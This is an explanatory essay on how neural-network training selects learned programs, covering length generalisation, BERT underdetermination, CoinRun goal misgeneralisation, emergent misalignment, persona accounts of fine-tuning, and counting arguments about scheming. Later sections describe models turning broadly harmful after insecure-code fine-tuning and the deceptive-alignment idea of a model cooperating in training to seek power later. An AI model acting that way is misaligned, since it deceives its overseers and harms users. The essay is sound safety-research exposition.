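Testing a network on longer inputs than it trained on is a good way to tell which program it has learned, because a procedure that works at every length should still succeed, while a table or a length-specific shortcut should fail. In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer will tend to handle longer inputs if a short program built from operations natural to transformers solves the task at every length, and the training data are varied enough to rule out other short solutions.

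They defined "natural" precisely using RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer's layers do easily, such as looking up earlier positions that match a condition. Copying a list without repeated items has a short RASP-L program, and transformers extended it well to longer lists. Parity and ordinary addition do not seem to have one, and transformers did badly on them. Addition improved when the researchers reversed the digits of the answer and marked which positions corresponded, which makes the RASP-L program much simpler.

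This is close to the test needed in the dispute over simplicity, because the researchers chose the language to fit the architecture and then predicted which tasks the models would generalise on. The test still depends partly on human judgement, because people may fail to find a short program even when one exists.

Later work replaced some of that judgement with proof. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Xinting Huang and colleagues, 2025) defined a class of functions that an idealised learner is guaranteed to extend to longer inputs. Its experiments largely matched the predictions, including success on tasks inside the class and failure on parity. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Andy Yang and colleagues, 2025) proved that programs in a related language can do more with more layers of operations. The theory also predicted how many layers trained transformers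 needed to extend a family of tasks to longer sequences.

These results support a version of simplicity bias in which networks favour programs that are simple in a language determined by the architecture. But the guarantee by Huang and colleagues assumes a learner that always finds the best-regularised solution, and gradient descent may not find it. The tests also use small, artificial tasks, so they don't establish that a large model's knowledge of natural language takes the form of such programs.

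### Building programs piece by piece

Furman accepts that gradient descent cannot find every short program. He conjectures that training builds the programs it does find step by step. Simpler programs would lie along paths in weight space that lead to more complex ones, and programs that share parts would be close together. Gradient descent could then move from one program to the next without searching through all of them.

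Furman starts from the shape of the loss under squared error. If a function g has a lower loss than the network's current function f, then moving along a straight path from f towards g, by blending the two, also lowers the loss. It is less clear whether changes in the weights can follow that path closely enough. Furman suggests that they can when the programs are related in structure, though he calls the idea speculative and imprecise.

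Gradient descent may fail to find a program even when a downhill path leads to it, as parity shows. A straight downhill path runs from a network that always outputs zero to the correct parity, but there is one such path for every possible subset of the input bits, and the slopes at the start barely indicate which to take. For gradient descent to find a program, a path must connect it to simpler programs, and the gradient along the way must indicate that path. In a staircase function, learning each term makes the next one detectable.

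Some of the programs found in trained networks have useful partial versions. In modular addition, each frequency raises the right answer's score on its own, so a network can add frequencies one at a time. An induction head relies on a record of preceding tokens, which already helps to predict the next word from the last two. These cases fit the conjecture, but they were not predicted in advance, and one can usually find a plausible account of how a program developed after it has appeared.

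A fair test would fix the building blocks beforehand, perhaps as operations in RASP-L. Researchers would write two target programs of equal length, one whose partial versions improve the predictions and one whose partial versions are useless. The conjecture predicts that networks will learn the first program much sooner, that its partial versions will appear inside the network first, and that blocking an early piece will delay the pieces that use it. The conjecture would be seriously weakened if networks regularly learned long programs with useless partial versions with little extra training, or if the order of learning had no relation to the programs' structure.

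The leap results pass part of this test for sums of products. They also show a difference from Solomonoff induction that Furman emphasises. What gradient descent learns early affects what it can learn later, whereas an ideal Bayesian learner reaches the same conclusions from the same independent examples in any order.

### What remains of the strong claim

Training does not approximate a search over all efficient programs. Pseudorandom functions are efficient programs that training cannot find, but no other practical learner can find them either. Training also misses some programs that other practical learners can find. For example, Gaussian elimination quickly solves noiseless parity, while ordinary networks do not.

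Judging by the evidence, gradient descent tends to find programs that the architecture can run in its available steps and that can be built from small pieces, most of which improve the predictions as they are added. Among those programs, it may well be more likely to find ones that can be written with few of the architecture's own operations. Having the model write out its reasoning expands the set of programs that gradient descent can find, because the model can take more steps and training can use each step as a signal.

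This claim is informative only if researchers can tell which programs are reachable before they train the network. The leap provides a measure of this for certain mathematical functions, and RASP-L provides a rough one for simple sequence tasks. No comparable measure exists for natural language or images. It is still a hypothesis that these data contain enough intermediate steps to lead a network to the underlying programs.

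## What the view implies for predicting a trained model

Engineers choose a network's architecture, training data and training method. If training then selects a program that fits the data, the engineers may not know which program they have. Two programs can agree on every training example and disagree elsewhere. The two rules for the numbers 0 to 18, for example, disagreed about f(0). Philosophers of science call this underdetermination. It matters in practice only if training leaves important behaviour undetermined, and experiments on language and games show that it sometimes does.

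### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a narrower task, in this case judging whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies started from the same BERT weights and trained on the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier added on top.

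On new examples from the same source, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and any two copies gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of the examples on average. The researchers then tested the copies on sentences that expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer that a second sentence follows from the first whenever all its words appear in the first. This gives the right answer for "Finally she turned back to him" followed by "She turned to him", but the wrong one for "The doctor visited the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer visited the doctor". When the subject and object were swapped like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

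The ordinary test did not reveal this difference. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later researchers found the copies that relied on the shortcut and the copies that used grammar in separate basins of the loss. A basin is a region of weight space where the loss is low, and moving from one basin to another requires passing through weights with a higher loss. This gives some support to Furman's idea of an effective program, since the weights fell into groups that matched how the networks behaved on unfamiliar sentences.

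The result is hard to reconcile with a strict preference for the shortest program, which should have led all 100 copies to the same rule. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima, weight settings that no small change can improve, and that a network's bias is too weak to choose between them. On this evidence, even a good theory of the bias might give only the probability of each solution. BERT is much smaller than current language models, which have little trouble with swapped subjects and objects, but copies of a larger model can still differ in ways that tests don't cover.

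### The coin at the end of the level

A similar ambiguity can affect what a system appears to aim for. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right.

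When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It was still good at avoiding obstacles. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" had always earned the same reward, and the agent's behaviour after the change fitted "go right". Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from ordinary incompetence. They also considered whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level, but further experiments favoured "go right".

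The agent did miss the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. *CoinRun* (2023) found a similar small advantage and suggests that the agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, so it covered more ground and touched more coins by accident. The advantage therefore need not mean that the agent was weakly pursuing coins.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. In *CoinRun*, an agent with a different learning algorithm, ACE, also learned the right goal. It kept learning on levels with moved coins but received no information about rewards there.

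These remedies add examples on which the two rules disagree, or at least show the agent some levels where the rules would disagree. Somebody therefore has to notice the ambiguity, or have access to the new conditions, before relying on the agent. This is easy with a coin and much harder with a language model that answers questions on every subject.

### Whether the bias could have predicted it

A preference for simple programs explains the CoinRun result, because an agent that always runs right doesn't need to recognise a coin. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute for the intended goal when the substitute uses simpler features or earns feedback more often. But it is easy to call a rule simple after seeing that the agent learned it.

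In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. "Go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" are about equally short in English, so program length gives no obvious reason to expect the agent to follow colour. To predict the result, researchers would need to know how easily this network detects each feature.

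This is a practical form of the language problem. The work on RASP-L dealt with it for simple sequence tasks by listing easy operations, but nobody has a similar list for image-based agents or conversation. For those systems, "training prefers simple rules" is a useful reason to look for shortcuts, but it isn't enough to identify which shortcut the system has learned.

### From insecure code to general malice

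In a more surprising case, Jan Betley and others reported in 2025 that fine-tuning language models on code with security flaws made them behave badly in unrelated conversations, a result known as emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the models giving toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general prompts. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational.

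In that last comparison, the code still had security flaws, but presenting it differently changed how the model generalised, so the flaws alone cannot explain the effect.

"Write insecure code" and "cause harm whenever possible" both fit the original training examples. The second rule might be easier for a model that already represents harm in general to express, because the first needs an extra condition to confine the harm to code. An engineer might still expect the model to learn the first, since it seems more cautious and would seem to require less change. Soligo and others (2026) argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment on one task. Researchers have proposed that the broad solution is simpler, or more stable when the weights change.

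Either explanation would fit the earlier work on grokking, in which weight decay favoured the circuit that could produce the same scores with smaller weights. But "simple" here has to mean simple for a model already trained on a large body of text. Neither rule would be simple for an untrained network, which has no representation of harm or code.

### Characters from the training text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, develops this idea into a way of predicting the effects of fine-tuning. In their account, a language model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, because predicting a story or a forum discussion requires some model of the people in it. Later training refines one of these characters, the assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, one asks what sort of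 character would give that answer to that prompt, and expects the assistant to become more like that character.

The strictest version treats fine-tuning as updating probabilities over characters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model initially assigns a probability of 98 per cent to a careful engineer, 1 per cent to a malicious one and 1 per cent to a careless one. The careful engineer inserts an unrequested flaw in 1 per cent of programs, the malicious one in 50 per cent and the careless one in 30 per cent. After training on one flawed program, the probabilities become about 55 per cent for the careful engineer, 28 per cent for the malicious one and 17 per cent for the careless one. After a second, they are about 3, 71 and 26 per cent, which makes the malicious engineer the most likely character.

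If the user had asked for flawed code, all three engineers might have supplied it equally often, and the probabilities would not have changed. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain inoculation prompting, in which researchers add a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. Models trained on the same insecure code with such a request do not become broadly misaligned. The account also explains why a model trained to use archaic names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were a character living in the nineteenth century.

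Research on the internals of models supports part of this. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a feature that, when strengthened, pushed GPT-4o towards misaligned answers more than any other. The pretraining documents that activated it most strongly quoted morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found comparable features in four open-weight models. Strengthening individual features in normal models produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal. Among a million web documents, the passages most closely connected with these features included recurring stories about villains and domination.

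Marks and colleagues connect their account with the inductive bias of training. A model that can already imitate people pursuing many kinds of goals has most of what it needs to act as an assistant. Adapting that ability should be easier than building a separate one, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. This resembles Furman's proposal that gradient descent builds new programs from parts the network already has. On this account, the pretraining text is also a better guide to behaviour than the length of a program written from scratch.

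The account is less precise than the calculation with the three engineers suggests, because someone has to decide which characters would write the flawed code. A malicious, careless or sarcastic character might write it, and each leads to different predictions. Language models have also given 9.11 as larger than 9.9, and strings of near-gibberish can make them answer harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a model that imitates the assistant badly. They may be right, but the account is difficult to refute if the same explanation could be given for almost any failed prediction.

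They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the account covers. In one of their tests, a coin flip decided whether the user would ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 to solve a problem about dice or to plan the poisoning of a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message, and it gave "heads", which led to the dice problem, a probability of 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many versions of this test, the pretrained model typically gave each side about 50 per cent. The assistant's preferences had apparently affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

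### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that a change of character is the right explanation. They fine-tuned six language models on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, using 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, they recorded each model's internal activity on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts, then measured how far the activity for each test prompt was from the average for the training prompts.

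After fine-tuning, the models tended to give more harmful answers to test prompts that were closer to the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. For the original models, it was −0.07. Models instructed to play an evil character showed no such trend, which suggests that the effect of fine-tuning on bad data differs from a complete switch to an evil character.

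The format of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote the training examples without changing their content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into computer functions that returned it. The rate of misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 per cent. They also extracted the direction of internal activity associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice. This made the second model more misaligned, although removing the direction extracted from that model itself had made it less so.

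The correlation may look stronger than it would in a real forecast because the researchers reported the layer where it was strongest, though the pattern appeared in many layers. For the three sets of bad advice, prompts that allowed more freedom in the answer were also closer to the training data, which could explain some of the effect. Li and colleagues found no such relationship for insecure code, so closeness to the training data does not explain that result.

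Their result resembles a kernel method, in which each training example influences the answers to similar inputs. But the measure of similarity comes from pretraining, so it already reflects whatever the model learned there about medicine, advice and harm. Fine-tuning could therefore work much like interpolation even if pretraining had built elaborate programs. The persona and distance accounts may both be partly right, since a model could learn to imitate a harmful character mainly in conversations that resemble its training data. Researchers can calculate the distance measure before they fine-tune the model, which is an advantage for predicting which prompts will cause trouble.

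### Describing a character and writing a program

Anthropic already tries to use pretrained characters to influence its models. Marks and colleagues describe Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, as partly an attempt to create a new example of what an AI assistant can be. They think adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data should also help.

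Zack M. Davis sets a much higher standard in *Prologue to Terrified Comments on Claude's Constitution* (March 2026), which links to Furman's essay. Davis writes that a believable plan for aligning AI would rest on a detailed understanding of intelligence and human values. The engineers would know what each part of the human brain does and how to write code that does the same. One reader objected that this amounted to wishing researchers had done better with the previous approach to AI.

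On the program view, a description of good character can change which program training selects, but the people who wrote the description still haven't written the program. Whether they need Davis's level of understanding depends on how reliably the description works in situations the training data did not include.

### Learned optimisers

Some researchers worry particularly about one kind of learned program, an optimiser. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that training might produce a network that contains some representation of an objective and searches for actions that achieve it. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser, to distinguish it from the training process, which is also an optimiser.

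Their argument relies partly on simplicity. A chess program that stores the right move for every position would be impossibly long, but one that looks ahead and scores the resulting positions can be short, so a preference for short programs could favour search. However, the objective inside the network only has to produce good results during training, so it might differ from the one the engineers intended.

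The most serious case is known as deceptive alignment. Suppose a network has an objective that extends beyond the current training step, and predicts that training will change it if it performs badly but that this threat will eventually end. Performing well during training then serves its objective, whatever that objective is. An honest network would give the same answers, so training data alone can't distinguish the two.

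CoinRun illustrates only part of this argument. The agent behaved as if it had the wrong goal, but an agent with no internal goal, only a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles, would behave the same way. Langosco and colleagues define goals by behaviour, so their experiments do not show that the agent searched. Search also takes time, and a network with a fixed number of layers has little of it in a single pass. A model that reasons in writing has much more time, so this limit is less reassuring about current systems than it was about those of 2019.

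### What the counting arguments count

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines how likely deceptive behaviour is. He calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training to gain power later. One argument that scheming is likely is that more possible schemers than non-schemers would do well in training. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all of them give it a reason to cooperate for now. On this argument, we should expect training to find a schemer unless something favours the other models.

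Carlsmith put more weight on a looser version, which rests only on there being many ways to be a schemer and no strong reason to rule them out. He estimated the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent if developers used ordinary training methods on goal-directed models sophisticated enough to scheme.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new inputs than succeed. Networks do generalise, so they concluded that this way of counting must be flawed. Hubinger answered that they had counted functions, and that a sound argument requires counting programs or settings of the weights.

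When the small network with seven binary inputs trains on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations, 2⁶⁴ functions fit the data, and only one of them is right about all of the remaining 64. If each of these functions were equally likely, the network would have a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of learning the right one.

Suppose the rule takes 20 bits to write as a program. Another program could follow the rule on the training inputs and store arbitrary answers for the other 64. It would need 20 bits for the rule, 64 for the answers and perhaps 10 to join the two parts, or 94 in total. If each extra bit halves a program's weight, all 2⁶⁴ programs of this kind have a combined weight of 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻⁹⁴ = 2⁻³⁰. The rule alone has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, so it is about a thousand times as likely as all of them together.

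The result of counting weight settings depends on the network. Mingard and colleagues found that their tanh networks generalised well on simple targets only when the starting weights were small.

Belrose and Pope are therefore right that a bare count of possibilities proves nothing, and Hubinger is right that their example does not discredit every argument of this type. But replacing functions with programs does not settle whether schemers are likely. Suppose all the candidates have the same ability to plan and differ only in their goals. If the intended goal takes h bits to describe, a model with that goal has a weight of 2⁻ʰ. Schemers can have almost any long-term goal, and the weights of all possible goals add up to at most 1. Schemers as a group therefore lose little weight for their choice of goal, but they need extra code to work out that they should cooperate for now. If that code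 takes s bits, their total weight is at most about 2⁻ˢ.

If h = 30 and s = 20, schemers could be favoured by about a thousand to one. If the values are swapped, honest models are favoured by at least as much. Nobody has measured either quantity in a real model. A pretrained model may already represent helpfulness, which would make h small, but it may also represent strategic deception, which would make s small. Carlsmith expected differences in the simplicity of goals to matter little.

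Belrose and Pope object more fundamentally to the assumption that a model stores its goal in a separate place. If goals are only a convenient description of many learned tendencies, there is no h to measure. Researchers studying the internals of large models have identified features that affect a model's character but have not found a component that holds its goal, so this evidence does not settle the question.

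The count also leaves out how gradient descent reaches a program. Reasoning about how to deceive the trainers improves training performance only if a model already has a long-term goal and understands its situation well enough to act on that goal. A partly developed schemer might therefore gain nothing from the parts it has, just as a partly correct guess at a parity gains nothing. Carlsmith considers a way around this, in which the model first develops a long-term goal for other reasons and later learns enough about its situation. Counting finished programs can't show whether learning happens in that order.

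### Predicting from the mechanism

Researchers can avoid some of these arguments by examining the program that training has produced. This works well for modular addition. Someone who knows that a network uses the Pizza method can predict, without running the network, which pairs of numbers each of its circles will work poorly for.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Jason Gross et al., 2024) proves a minimum accuracy for each of 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. The simplest proof runs the network on every possible list, but that already means about 17 million lists when each has four numbers with 64 possible values. A shorter proof can use the network's mechanism. If attention picks out the largest number and later steps copy it to the output, it may be enough to show that no smaller number can take too much attention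 away from it.

The researchers compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding gave a better guarantee. This provides a way to test an explanation without relying on whether people find it convincing. But a proof must allow for the worst effect that each small irregularity in the weights could have, and these allowances add up until the guarantee is weak. Large models have far more irregularities, and for most of their tasks nobody can list all the possible inputs or define a correct answer.

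*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), by Victoria Li and others, tried a less demanding method. They trained hundreds of transformers on an artificial classification task in which more than one rule fit the training examples. Some networks applied a hierarchical rule to unfamiliar inputs and others did not. For example, a hierarchical rule for brackets would check that they are correctly nested, while a simpler rule might only count them. Networks whose attention showed a hierarchical pattern on familiar inputs were more likely to follow the hierarchical rule on unfamiliar ones.

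An ordinary test score could not provide this kind of forecast for the 100 copies of BERT. The forecast worked even when removing the attention pattern showed that the network did not rely on it to apply the rule. In such cases the pattern accompanied the rule and was useful for prediction, but it did not explain how the network applied the rule. However, researchers discovered what the pattern meant by comparing hundreds of networks, and a company that trains one very large model has no such population to study. A pattern that is a reliable sign in small transformers may also mean nothing in a large one.

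### Whether scaling has a ceiling

In the discussion of his essay, Furman argued that if deep learning resembles Solomonoff induction, we should by default expect larger systems to keep improving, because there is no reason in principle to expect a hard ceiling. He added that limits on efficiency or data could still stop progress. *Deep learning as program synthesis* notes that AlphaGo's success at Go and AlphaFold's at predicting protein structures surprised experts in those fields, and takes this as a sign that nobody understood what the networks were doing.

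The inference depends on the strong claim, which the parity results count against. The lack of a limit on what a network could represent also guarantees very little. Polynomials have no such limit either, but few people would conclude that polynomial regression will keep improving until it can write software.

In the hidden parity problem with 50 inputs, each further hidden bit multiplies the number of examples that gradient descent needs by about 50. Inefficient learning could therefore stop a system from improving on such a problem at any practical size, even if the system had no ceiling in principle. Data can impose another limit. If two programs predict all the available text equally well, the text provides no evidence about which is right, however large the network. Finding the right one would require new observations or a bias that happened to favour it.

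None of this establishes that a ceiling is near. People who predicted one have often been wrong, as the ARC scores showed. But those scores do not support a simple case for scaling either, because the large gains came from models reasoning at length before answering rather than from size alone.
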